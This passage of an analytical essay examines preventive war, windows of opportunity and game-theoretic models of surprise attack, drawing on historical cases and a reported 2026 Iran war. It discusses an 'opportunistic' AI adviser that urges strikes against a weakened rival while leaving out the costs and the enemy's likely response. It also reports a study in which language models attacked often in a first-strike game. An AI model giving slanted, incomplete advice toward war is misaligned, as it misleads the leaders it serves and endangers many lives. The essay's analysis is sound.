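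This no longer holds if B can order the missiles secretly. B would then give A 0.7 of the gas now, as a permanently weak B would, and keep 0.7 for itself in September. Its total would be 1.0 (0.3 now and 0.7 in September) instead of 0.6. If the order costs B little, A's leaders have to assume that B has placed it, and they attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that states may strike preventively without conclusive evidence that a rival is arming.

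AI surveillance that reliably detected secret arming could therefore keep the peace, because B would have a reason to hold back and A would not have to guess. This works only if B knows that A would notice and B is safer holding back. An opportunistic adviser removes that safety by recommending an attack because B is weak, whether or not B has ordered missiles. If A's leaders follow such advice, B gets 0.2 either way and has no reason not to order them.

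### Correcting for an adviser's bias

Leaders can benefit from biased advice if they know about the bias. In a 1985 article in *The Journal of Politics*, Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision-maker who has to rely on imperfect advice can have good reason to consult someone who already leans the same way. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies this to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes a recommendation that goes against their bias, it gives the leader a warning that a neutral adviser could not.

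Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack would be worthwhile. A hawkish adviser recommends attacking whenever it would be worthwhile, and also in 80% of the cases where it would not. The leader should raise the estimate only to 56% if this adviser recommends attacking, but lower it to zero if the adviser recommends waiting.

Too much bias makes advice nearly useless, though. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model but lets the adviser choose its words to get its own way. Suppose the leader's net benefit from attacking could be anything from −0.8 to 1.2. Without advice, the leader attacks and is wrong 40% of the time. An adviser that shares the leader's leanings prevents all of these mistakes. An adviser that values every attack 0.7 more highly than the leader does will recommend attacking 95% of the time, and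 mistaken attacks fall only to 35%. An adviser so cautious that it values every attack more than 0.8 lower than the leader does has no influence, because the leader is eager enough to fight that they attack whatever it says.

Adding a second adviser may not solve the problem. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) find that advisers report honestly only while their bias stays below some limit, and that honesty is harder to sustain when the leader consults two of them. When these advisers lie, they do so to get the policy they want. Calvert's simpler account of a source with a known pattern of errors probably fits a language model better, since a language model can be biased without having a stake in the outcome.

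An opportunistic adviser is harder to correct for than a hawkish one. When it recommends a strike, A's leaders can infer that B's defences are down, but they would have to find out about B's submarines and allies elsewhere, because the adviser would have recommended the strike whatever those were like.

### When each effect prevails

Exaggeration matters most in disputes that are already close to war. With p2 at 0.4 and k at 0.1, A attacks if its leaders believe p1 is above 0.75. If p1 is actually 0.74, a slight overestimate is enough to cause an attack. If it is 0.5, the adviser has to overstate it by more than 0.25, and if it is 0.8, A attacks without any exaggeration. When war costs more, the adviser has to make a larger error to cause an attack. In the example with chances of 0.8 and 0.4, if the true cost of war is 0.5 per period, the adviser has to leave out more than three-fifths of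 it.

An accurate adviser's effect on the risk of war depends on the mistakes leaders would make without it. If staffs act on ten false windows of opportunity to attack for every real one they miss, the adviser can prevent up to ten wars for each one it makes possible. It can make more wars possible than it prevents when staffs are sceptical and a rival's secrecy hides real weaknesses. An opportunistic adviser finds the hidden windows but doesn't dismiss the false ones, so it makes new wars possible without preventing the mistaken ones.

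Excessive demands are most dangerous when A knows more about B's forces than about B's resolve. An AI system that reads satellite images is likely to create this imbalance, because resolve is harder to observe than missile batteries. The danger increases when a refusal would do A little harm and the two sides have no time for a second offer.

Deterrence prevails when the rival can choose whether to become stronger, knows that others would see it doing so, and can expect them to leave it alone if it refrains. A state planning a new weapons programme might be in that position. In the original island dispute, B has already ordered its missiles and will not cancel them, so A's readiness to strike in March cannot deter B from acquiring them.

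## What happens when the other side expects such advice?

B's leaders know that their missiles are gone, and they can guess what advice A's leaders are getting. They may even have read about the software, since the US Department of War announced its own Agent Network in a press release. B's leaders can act on their guess without seeing any of the advice, and A's leaders may in turn start to worry about what B expects.

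### Reciprocal fear as a game

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) introduced the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a story about a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

Suppose A and B must each decide tonight whether to wait or strike. If both wait, each gets 3. If one strikes while the other waits, the attacker gets 2 and the victim 0. If both strike, each gets 1. Both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, so the only reason for either to strike is fear that the other will.

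Let r be the chance, as A sees it, that B will strike. Waiting is worth 3(1 − r) to A, and striking is worth 2(1 − r) + r. Waiting is therefore better if

3 − 3r > 2 − r, which simplifies to r < 1/2.

Now suppose the gap in B's air defences raises the value of a surprise attack from 2 to 2.5. Waiting is then better only if 3 − 3r > 2.5 − 1.5r, or r < 1/3. A's leaders would strike at a lower level of suspicion than before, even though they still like peace best.

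Schelling's general rule compares the harm from two mistakes: striking a rival that would have waited, and waiting for a rival that strikes. A government should wait if the odds of an attack are lower than the harm from the first mistake divided by the harm from the second. An adviser that leaves out B's submarines understates the harm from the first, so a government following the rule would strike at lower odds of an attack.

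An opportunistic adviser can change a side's belief about the chance of an attack as well as the threshold at which it strikes. Suppose each side puts that chance at 0.4, so both wait. If the adviser persuades A's leaders that a surprise attack is worth 2.5, they value striking at 1.9 and waiting at 1.8, so they strike. Or A's leaders may ignore the adviser, but B, not knowing this, raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 0.6. B then values striking at 1.4 and waiting at 1.2, so it strikes. Two smaller changes can also lead to a strike together when neither would alone, as when A's leaders come to value a surprise attack at 2.2 and put the chance of an attack by B at 0.45.

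### Whether fear multiplies

Schelling found that these fears don't build on each other without limit when both sides calculate calmly. He gave each side a publicly known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. With the payoffs above, a chance of 0.2 on each side changes neither side's decision. If A's chance is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, B strikes in self-defence, and A, foreseeing this, strikes too. Fear either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain. A could therefore have a reputation for reckless advice for years without suffering for it, until that reputation worsened slightly and gave B reason to attack.

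When governments rely on imperfect warnings, their fear of each other can gradually build. A radar crew that needs little evidence to report an attack will sometimes mistake seagulls for bombers. Requiring more evidence reduces these false alarms but makes the crew more likely to miss a real attack. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival reason to be frightened too.

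Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 5% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 10%. If a new adviser adds five percentage points to A's basic chance, A's total rises to about 17% and B's to about 13%, even though B's own staff and equipment have not changed. The result depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If each added nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both chances would settle at 50% even without the adviser.

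Van Evera doubted this mechanism because states seldom realise that others fear them. An opportunistic adviser would probably not tell A's leaders that B fears them. Unaware of B's fear, they would be less likely to strike pre-emptively, but also less prepared if B struck first.

### Temptation and fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper; revised version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2010) separates two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a state gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is what it gains by attacking rather than waiting when the rival attacks. If lasting peace in the island dispute is worth 3, the predatory gain is 2 − 3 = −1 and the preemptive gain is 1 − 0 = 1.

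When both sides know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them, only the predatory motive matters, meaning the desire to gain by attacking a peaceful rival. Peace can last as long as neither side would gain from such an attack, no matter how terrible it would be to suffer a surprise attack.

This changes if each side has its own slightly different estimate of what peace is worth. A can't be sure that B thinks peace is worth keeping, or that B trusts A to think so. With two equal states, peace survives only if the predatory and preemptive gains add up to less than zero. In the island dispute they add up to exactly zero. If a surprise attack is worth 2.5, they add up to 0.5, and peace fails even when both sides' estimates are almost perfect. This condition is stricter than Schelling's because it requires the threshold for r to be above one half, whatever the two sides first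 believed about each other.

When the two states have different payoffs, peace requires the product of what each would lose by attacking a peaceful rival to exceed the product of their preemptive gains. If a surprise attack is worth 2.5 to A but still 2 to B, the first product is 0.5 and the second is 1, so peace fails even though only A is more tempted to attack. B could restore peace by moving its aircraft into shelters, if that cut B's preemptive gain from 1 to below 0.5 and left the other payoffs unchanged.

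The same uncertainty changes how weapons affect the risk of war. With full shared knowledge, larger arsenals on both sides always help keep the peace, and inequality between them always endangers it. With uncertainty, Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that moderately destructive weapons can make war more likely, because they increase the harm of being attacked first, while extremely destructive ones still deter. Great inequality can also calm a crisis, because the strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weak side gains little by attacking first.

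This makes B's behaviour hard to predict from its weakness alone. B has little reason to strike if the missing missiles leave it helpless either way, but a strong reason if they leave it with bombers that could do serious damage tonight and might be destroyed by tomorrow. Even when B has little reason to strike, it needs enough force to deter A from attacking, and the gap in its defences reduces that force.

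### A hawk who speaks in public

Advice can also become public, through a leak or because an official quotes it. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a third party who starts conflicts by making public statements. The leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and neither knows how averse the other is to acting hawkishly. The third party, an "extremist," knows the preferences of A's leader. Everyone knows that the extremist wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish.

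The statement works when each leader is more inclined to be hawkish if the other is. The extremist speaks only if A's leader is a waverer, who would choose the dovish action unless frightened out of it. B's leader understands this, expects A to turn hawkish, and does the same unless firmly dovish. A's leader then turns hawkish out of fear of B. Silence also does harm, though less, because B's leader infers from it that A's leader is not a waverer, and waverers would have been peaceful if left alone.

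In one example, being hawkish lowers each leader's payoff by an amount equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A hawk gains 0.2 by facing a dove, and the dove loses 0.6. The model gives these results.

| | No extremist | Extremist in A |
|---|---|---|
| B is hawkish after a statement | – | 60% |
| B is hawkish after silence | – | 35% |
| B is hawkish overall | 33% | 38% |
| A is hawkish overall | 33% | 44% |
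| Both are dovish | 44% | 36% |

The extremist speaks in only about a tenth of these disputes. Every type of leader on both sides, including A's most hawkish, would be better off without the extremist, who makes B more aggressive. Adding a second extremist in B would reduce the chance that both sides are dovish to 33% in this example. However, Baliga and Sjöström show that with other distributions of costs, a second extremist could make peace more likely.

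The leaders can't agree to ignore the statement, because it contains real information about A. An appeal for calm from either of them would prove little, since even a leader who planned to be hawkish would want the other to be dovish. A leader who failed to react might also look weak at home.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Contrary to the theory, the people who sent the messages did not use them strategically. Hawkish messages still made the players more likely to act hawkishly, and dovish messages made them less likely to do so.

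Most AI advice would be private. In this model, a private message to A's leader would change nothing, because the leader already knows everything the extremist knows. The model may apply better to the choice of adviser than to the advice. Baliga and Sjöström note that the hawkish action could be appointing a hawkish agent. A government might then adopt an opportunistic adviser mainly because it feared its rival was adopting one.

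All this depends on hawkishness provoking hawkishness. In some crises, a leader who expects the rival to be aggressive would rather back down, perhaps because a clash between two hawks would be ruinous. In the model, the hawkish extremist then has no influence. A reputation for exploiting weakness might even win A concessions in such a crisis. Leaders can't always tell beforehand which kind of crisis they are in.

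### Doubted promises

Suppose A promises not to attack this summer in return for part of the gas. B can predict what A's adviser will recommend, but not whether A's leaders will follow the advice. The leaders may not know either, because, as Schelling observed, a quick decision in a crisis can depend on who is present and which studies are finished.

These doubts can make a deal impossible. Let A's chance of winning be 0.7 and each side's cost of war 0.1, with no later shift in power. War is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so both gain from any deal that gives B between 0.2 and 0.4 of the gas. But suppose B would end up with only 0.15 if it signed a deal and A then attacked by surprise. If B thinks there is an even chance of this, it needs more than 0.25 to prefer the deal to fighting at once. If it puts the chance at four in five, it needs more than 0.4, so no deal is acceptable to both sides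 even though the military balance hasn't changed.

A can therefore lose by keeping an adviser whose recommendations it never follows, unless it can convince B of its restraint. Schelling argued that a state may gain by visibly limiting its ability to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

If B doesn't believe the promise, it may try to hide the gap, perhaps with dummy launchers. This protects B while the deception lasts. But once A's analysts suspect it, they may also stop believing in B's real launchers, which would make it harder for B to deter an attack even after it has rearmed.

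B might instead rush its missiles into service in June. That would shorten its exposure by three months, but if A found out in May, an opportunistic adviser would recommend striking immediately because only a few weeks remained. B therefore has reason to rearm secretly as well as quickly. If it can do neither, and expects to lose its bombers if it waits, it may strike first.

A strong state may also pretend to be weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) uses China's entry into the Korean War as an example. In late 1950 American leaders saw few of the preparations they would have expected from a government that meant to fight. In November their command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, marching them by night and hiding them by day. These troops defeated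 the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

China's secrecy is puzzling, because a visible army might have deterred the advance. Slantchev argues that a strong state wants its rival to think it strong while they bargain and weak if they fight. In his model, a strong state sometimes makes only the modest demand that a weak state would make, accepting worse terms for the chance of surprise. A state that doesn't show strength is therefore not necessarily weak. An adviser that searches for weakness would be especially easy to fool in this way, and B would know which signs of weakness to show it.

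### Language models in a game of first strikes

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put language models in a repeated game that resembles these models of surprise attack. In each period, players chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Games could last up to ten periods, but players in the baseline version knew only that the number was unknown. Chupilkin also ran one version with three players, one with an announced end after ten periods, and one with public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played every version 20 times, for 320 games in all. Each model played against copies of itself, as in some of Payne's simulated crises.

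The instructions ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a player who did nothing was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while the other attacked. In a single round, attacking is therefore the better move whatever the other player does. In Schelling's game, by contrast, peace is better than a successful surprise attack. The only reason for restraint in Chupilkin's game is the hope of further peaceful rounds, so a high rate of war in the baseline is weak evidence that the models are unusually aggressive, and the differences between versions are more informative.

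| Share of games that ended in war | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

The known end had the largest effect, and even Sonnet went from complete restraint to war in every game. Theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the tenth period, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Several models wrote out this argument before attacking. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first period. A known end is only loosely like a closing window of opportunity, because A and B will still be neighbours after September and can still punish or reward each other.

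Adding a third player would make war more common even if each player were no more aggressive, because one more player could start it. But the players also became more aggressive. In the baseline, 79 of 160 players (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-player version. The share of the models' written explanations that Chupilkin classed as precautionary or preemptive also rose, from 28% to 34%. These explanations are not a reliable record of what caused a choice, but they changed in the same direction as the behaviour. GPT-5's explanation was that attacking would benefit it if the others were peaceful and protect it if they were not, which combines the predatory and preemptive motives.

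Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, and some players did use them well. One GPT-5 player, for example, promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance. But players could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first period, as did 51 of the 52 in the baseline. Almost all of the fall in war therefore came before any player had read a message. The models may have held back because they expected to be able to communicate, or the mention of messages in their instructions may have made the game seem more cooperative.

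## Do states attack when a window opens?

Political scientists disagree about how often governments attack when they see a window of opportunity. In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*, Lebow (1984) doubted that they usually do. Germany's behaviour in 1905 supports him. Russia, France's main ally, had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so France would have had to fight Germany almost alone. The German government pressed France over Morocco, then settled for a conference. It went to war nine years later, after Russia had largely recovered.

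Van Evera gives windows much more weight. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from windows, including windows that leaders only imagined, and he finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed. The political scientist Dale Copeland goes further and argues that fear of decline is the main cause of major wars. Levy thinks it is more useful to ask when an expected decline leads to war, since Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war.

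The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Van Evera points out that Lebow himself, in an earlier book, found that the expectation of decline had done much to motivate the leaders who provoked several dangerous crises. A window may prompt leaders to risk a war far more often than to start one. What they expect to happen once the window closes also matters. In 1905 the Germans saw an opportunity but few of them expected disaster if they let it pass, whereas by 1914 many did.

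### Germany, Japan and Iraq

During the July 1914 crisis, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, argued that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now", because France and Russia had not finished enlarging their armies. According to Levy, German military leaders expected to be able to beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared a war against Russia and France together after 1917.

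The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted to crush Serbia. He did not set out to start a wider war, but he accepted the risk because he thought that if one had to come, it had better come soon. The publicist Viktor Naumann called Russia's response a "touchstone". By this reasoning, if Russia fought over Serbia, it would have fought later anyway, and Germany would gain by finding out while it was still strong. Even a general war could therefore seem useful. But the reasoning was circular, because it assumed that Russia would fight only if it already planned a war, and a government may defend a friend under attack without any such plan.

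The German general staff concealed from the civilians that its mobilisation plan included a surprise attack, within days, on the Belgian fortresses at Liège, which controlled the way into France. Van Evera writes that Germany's top civilian leaders, unaware of this, conducted their diplomacy as though they could mobilise and still have time to bargain.

Van Evera judges that the window was an illusion. Russia's build-up was real, but Germany had much less chance of winning quickly before it was complete than the generals supposed. Germany lost the war, and by the end of 1918 about two million of its soldiers had died and its monarchy had fallen. Earlier that year Bethmann Hollweg had admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, "but not in two years".

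In 1941, Japan's leaders had estimates of how quickly their window to attack would close. Naval planners thought Japan needed at least half the strength of the US Navy to have a chance of winning. They expected Japan to have 70% of US strength in late 1941, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The war in Europe had left the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia almost undefended, and the United States had moved a quarter of its fleet to the Atlantic. In July, the Americans stopped selling Japan oil. Japan's stocks would last two years at most, and its navy alone was burning 400 tons an hour.

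The army and navy staffs pressed for war. "We are getting weaker," Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, told a policy conference in September. When ministers wanted more analysis in October, the army's chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, said, "We can't devote four or five days to study." The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, thought a compromise with the United States was possible. General Hideki Tojo, who replaced him that month, objected that a compromise would take too long to arrange. The new finance and foreign ministers opposed war because they doubted it was inevitable. Van Evera finds that the top policy group never seriously discussed in any of these meetings whether Japan could win.

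Japan's naval advantage was real but far too small to exploit, because the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial power. The attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded militarily, but it united the American public behind a war that ended with Japan's surrender in 1945. Van Evera thinks a few months' delay might have prevented the war, since Japan's plans assumed a German victory that looked much less likely by the spring of 1942. Copeland thinks Japan's leaders chose to attack as the lesser evil because they expected to lose access to resources the country needed. Levy cites a finding from psychology that people take bigger risks when all their options look like losses. If that was true of Japan's leaders, a more accurate estimate of the odds might not have stopped them.

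Iraq's window in 1980 was the most real of the three. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government purged the officer corps, and the United States stopped supplying spare parts for the American aircraft and tanks that the Shah had bought. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, wanted to regain the rights over the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between the two countries, that Iraq had conceded in 1975 when Iran was much stronger. He also had reason to fear the future, because Iranian leaders were calling on Iraq's Shia majority to overthrow him. Iranian exiles assured him that Iran's army would not fight and that its government would fall. The decision to invade was largely his own, and few people around him dared to contradict him.

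On 22 September Iraqi aircraft bombed Iran's airfields, imitating Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. Most of the Iranian planes survived in concrete shelters, and Iran's air force struck back the next day. The invasion rallied Iranians behind the new government, which released imprisoned pilots and sent huge numbers of volunteers to the front. By the middle of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its lost territory and was invading Iraq. The war lasted until 1988, killed hundreds of thousands of people and left the border roughly where it had been. Saddam and the exiles were right about the purges and the spare parts but wrong about how Iranians would react. An opportunistic adviser likewise neglects how the enemy will react to an attack.

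These three results are fairly typical of Van Evera's cases. He names ten windows that attackers tried to use although they were imaginary or too small, including France's in 1870 and Israel's in 1956. He names only three that attackers used successfully: Japan's in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the United States' against Iraq in 1991. He judged all of them with hindsight, and a gamble that failed was not necessarily a bad one. Still, ten failures and three successes are poor support for advice that waiting is riskier than attacking.

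### Windows left unused

In late 1887 the German general staff gave Otto von Bismarck much the same advice it would give Bethmann Hollweg in 1914. Its chief, Helmuth von Moltke (uncle of the 1914 chief), and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, wanted to join Austria in attacking Russia before Russian forces near the frontier grew any stronger. Bismarck refused. He compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death and argued that no statesman could see far enough ahead to be certain a later war was coming.

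Bismarck was sometimes willing to attack when a window opened. As Van Evera notes, he went to war with Austria in 1866 partly because it had not finished reforming its army and the other powers were, for the moment, willing to stay out. But that war had a limited aim and an isolated enemy. By 1887 Germany had little left to gain, and a war with Russia would probably have brought in France. Between 1887 and 1914, the chancellors' judgement changed more than the generals' advice did.

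The United States also had a window after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. It had far more bombs than its rival but could expect the lead to shrink. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examines how American officials responded, and Van Evera uses it to test his own theory. At first the officials felt weak despite their larger arsenal. General Omar Bradley guessed that in a global war begun in November 1950 "we might be in danger of losing". So officials behaved cautiously and rearmed. Annual defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6% to 12.8% of national product.

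As American forces grew, American plans became bolder. In 1950 and 1951 the United States planned not to send an armed probe if Soviet forces closed the routes to West Berlin, and not to fight a general war if they attacked the city. From 1952 it planned to send the probe in the first case and fight the war in the second. It also at first opposed any response to a Chinese intervention in Indochina, but later planned to respond by attacking China itself. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate". The following June the joint chiefs of staff urged him to press American demands while the atomic advantage lasted.

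He did not start a war, and Van Evera accepts that his theory failed to predict this and is therefore limited. Van Evera gives several reasons. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to catch up but not to overtake them, so losing the lead did not seem to threaten the country's survival. Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death in 1953, and some officials stopped thinking war was inevitable. They also expected a preventive war to bring heavy losses and condemnation from allies. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it very uncharacteristic of politicians to gamble "at unlimited stakes" for a speculative gain in the distant future. Starting a war brings immediate losses, and a leader who waits can leave the later dangers to a successor.

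Scholars disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war during the Cold War. Trachtenberg believes the impulse towards it was much stronger than many had realised. Two reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work, Betts and Dülffer, thought he slightly overstated it.

Restraint can also be a mistake. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany, but by 1937 Germany was spending about twice as much as the two combined. When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the two governments let him. Levy cites research by Scott Silverstone, who found that they feared even a successful attack would leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate order. The British also thought that Germany's coming advantage would be temporary. By 1940, an adviser that had urged France to act in 1936 would have looked wise. That year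 the Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, remarked that France should have attacked earlier, but that Germany "got through the danger zone" because its opponents had not guessed its aims.

### The window that did not exist

The term "window" comes from American worries about Soviet missiles. Van Evera dates its use for a shift in power to the 1970s and reports that people credit it to James Wade, a US Defense Department official. By the end of that decade, many American analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles with only 210 of its own 1,400. The "window of vulnerability" was the period between that point and the middle or late 1980s, when new American missiles were expected to be ready.

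Prominent figures shared the fear. *The Nitze Scenario* recounts that Paul Nitze, a veteran official and arms negotiator, published charts predicting an immense Soviet lead in the weight its missiles could carry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) observed that Western analysts had quickly recast their own window of vulnerability as a Soviet window of opportunity, and that Henry Kissinger was warning of five to seven perilous years. Another article in the magazine pointed out that no Soviet authority could be quoted in support of the idea.

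In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence-industry adviser to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee.

| | US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss distance of the improved missiles deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Pressure that missile silos could withstand (pounds per square inch) | 5,000 to 25,000 | 1,500 at most |
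| Warheads on land-based missiles in the late 1980s | About 10,000 | 6,200–6,500 planned |
| Able to destroy at least three-quarters of US land-based missiles | By 1981 | Barely, in 1991 |

The miss distance matters most, because a warhead has to land very close to a concrete silo to destroy it. By the standard formula, halving that distance raises the chance of destroying the silo as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

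Part of the error came from an attempt to improve the advice. In 1976 the government gave an outside panel, known as Team B, the same intelligence as its own analysts and asked for an alternative assessment. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Afterwards the official estimate of the miss distance for the missiles then in service fell from 470 metres to about 400. According to Kataev's papers, the true figure was 650 to 700, so the original analysts had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy and the revision increased the error.

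Soviet leaders had little temptation to attack in this case. Podvig finds no sign in the documents that they planned a first strike. They spent heavily on missiles that could survive an attack, and they abandoned a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate. Even a perfect strike on the American silos would have left the United States with submarines and bombers that could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. A presidential commission settled the issue in 1983 by reporting that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. By then the supposed window had helped to justify a large American arms build-up.

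### Counting wars and counting windows

Case studies cannot show how often windows lead to war. Van Evera chose his three test cases for their good records, and two of them also for their very large windows. He did not run a test across many countries because collecting data on windows throughout history would have taken enormous effort.

Bell and Johnson (2015) tested the theory of preventive war in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*. The theory is about the changes in power that leaders expect, so measuring present power was not enough. They built a statistical model of future power and used it to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war. Looking at pairs of states, they found that one was more likely to attack when the other's prospects were improving, as the theory predicts. The risk of attack can still be small even after a large proportional increase,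 because most pairs of states are at peace in most years.

In *The Past and Future of War*, by contrast, Lebow used a data set of wars since 1648 and found that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security and far more often for standing. He also found no support for rationalist theories of war. Both findings could be true, because an expected decline may raise the chance of war without being the main motive. Deciding which motive was the main one also takes considerable judgement. A scholar could attribute Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 to fear or to standing and find plenty of quotations to support either.

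All such studies have trouble detecting the windows that matter here. Levy points out that the usual indicators, such as the size of armies, economies and populations, capture slow changes in power. They miss sudden ones, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which alarmed Japan before 1904, or the Czech arms deal with Egypt, which alarmed Israel in 1955. Six months without air-defence missiles would not show up in them. A forecast based on real capabilities also cannot detect a window that leaders only imagined.

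Selection also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a window that ends in a concession does not appear in a list of wars. Suppose there are 100 disputes with a window. In 70 of them the exposed side gives way or the two sides strike a bargain, in 25 the window closes and nothing happens, and 5 end in war. Suppose another 1,000 disputes have no window, and 10 of them end in war. In this example a window makes war five times as likely, and it also determines who gives way in many of the disputes that end peacefully. A historian who starts with the 15 wars will find a window in a third of them, while one who starts with the windows will find that states attack in only one case in 20 and may conclude that windows hardly matter. This is one reason why Lebow's doubts and Van Evera's list of wars can both be sound.

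### The war on Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran had lost its ally in Syria in 2024, and its air defences had been heavily damaged in the 2025 war with Israel. *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), Ynet's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that senior aides and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Donald Trump before the attack that Iran was at its weakest in decades and that he had a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme. Ynet's Hebrew edition adds that Netanyahu urged Trump to "exploit an opportunity", while Vice President JD Vance argued that Iran would give up its nuclear programme through negotiation.

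This is a classic window argument. Kocher wrote years earlier, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that an American war to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons would count as preventive. But the accounts concern what advisers told the president in private. They don't establish how much the argument influenced him or that he made it in public. When the attack began, his government also called on Iranians to overthrow their rulers, which is a larger aim than delaying a weapons programme.

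Trump also heard arguments against attacking. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, reportedly warned him that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring to power a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons. She also expected Iran to move to close the Strait of Hormuz and to strike American forces and allies. Senior officers warned of casualties and depleted weapons stocks. According to the Hebrew account, Trump replied that they would deal with everything.

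He had said the war would be over within six weeks, but almost six months later it was still going on. By Ynet's figures, it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members and wounded another 756 Americans. The dead supreme leader's son had succeeded him, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards were attacking ships in the strait. "This was all predictable and predicted," said Eric Brewer, a former official now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. The White House maintained that it had destroyed Iran's military and nuclear programme and could now break its economy. The story calls for some caution, because people who had warned against the war had every reason by August to make sure that reporters knew it. Even so, if the account is roughly right, Trump had information about how Iran might respond and discounted it.

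Trump accepted the case for attacking in February but turned down two further plans after seeing the harm a war could do. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran*, Israel had prepared a multi-day operation for the weekend of 10 October, whose targets included nuclear facilities, civilian infrastructure and the regime. Trump stopped it a few weeks before the American midterm elections. International Business Times' *Netanyahu Reportedly Sought to Resume Strikes Against Iran This Week* (2026) reported that Netanyahu tried again at the end of November, saying that Israel would strike alone but asking for American help with its defences, and met resistance in Washington. Trump wanted Israel to form a stable government first and doubted Netanyahu's claim that Iran was developing chemical weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's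 *Donald Trump opposes renewed strikes on Iran before Israel forms stable government*.

### An adviser that removes hesitation

The advisers in these accounts were people, so any lesson for AI advisers is an inference. The cases suggest that leaders have usually had someone to tell them that the enemy is weak and time is running out, as Moltke, Nagano and the Iranian exiles did. In Japan in 1941, an opportunistic AI might have changed nothing, because advisers making this argument had already prevailed over the doubters.

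An opportunistic AI adviser could matter more when a leader is wavering. Bismarck doubted that anyone could foresee the next war. Eisenhower's government worried about the cost, its allies and whether war was coming at all. A comparison of forces leaves out these concerns. If the adviser made the military case for attacking faster and more fluently than a human staff, the reasons for waiting might come to seem like timidity.

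An AI adviser could also help a determined leader overcome other people's hesitation. In 1939 Hitler relied heavily on window arguments to win over his generals, some of whom had plotted against him the year before. He told them the favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years. A leader in that position could ask a language model for as many such arguments as he needed.

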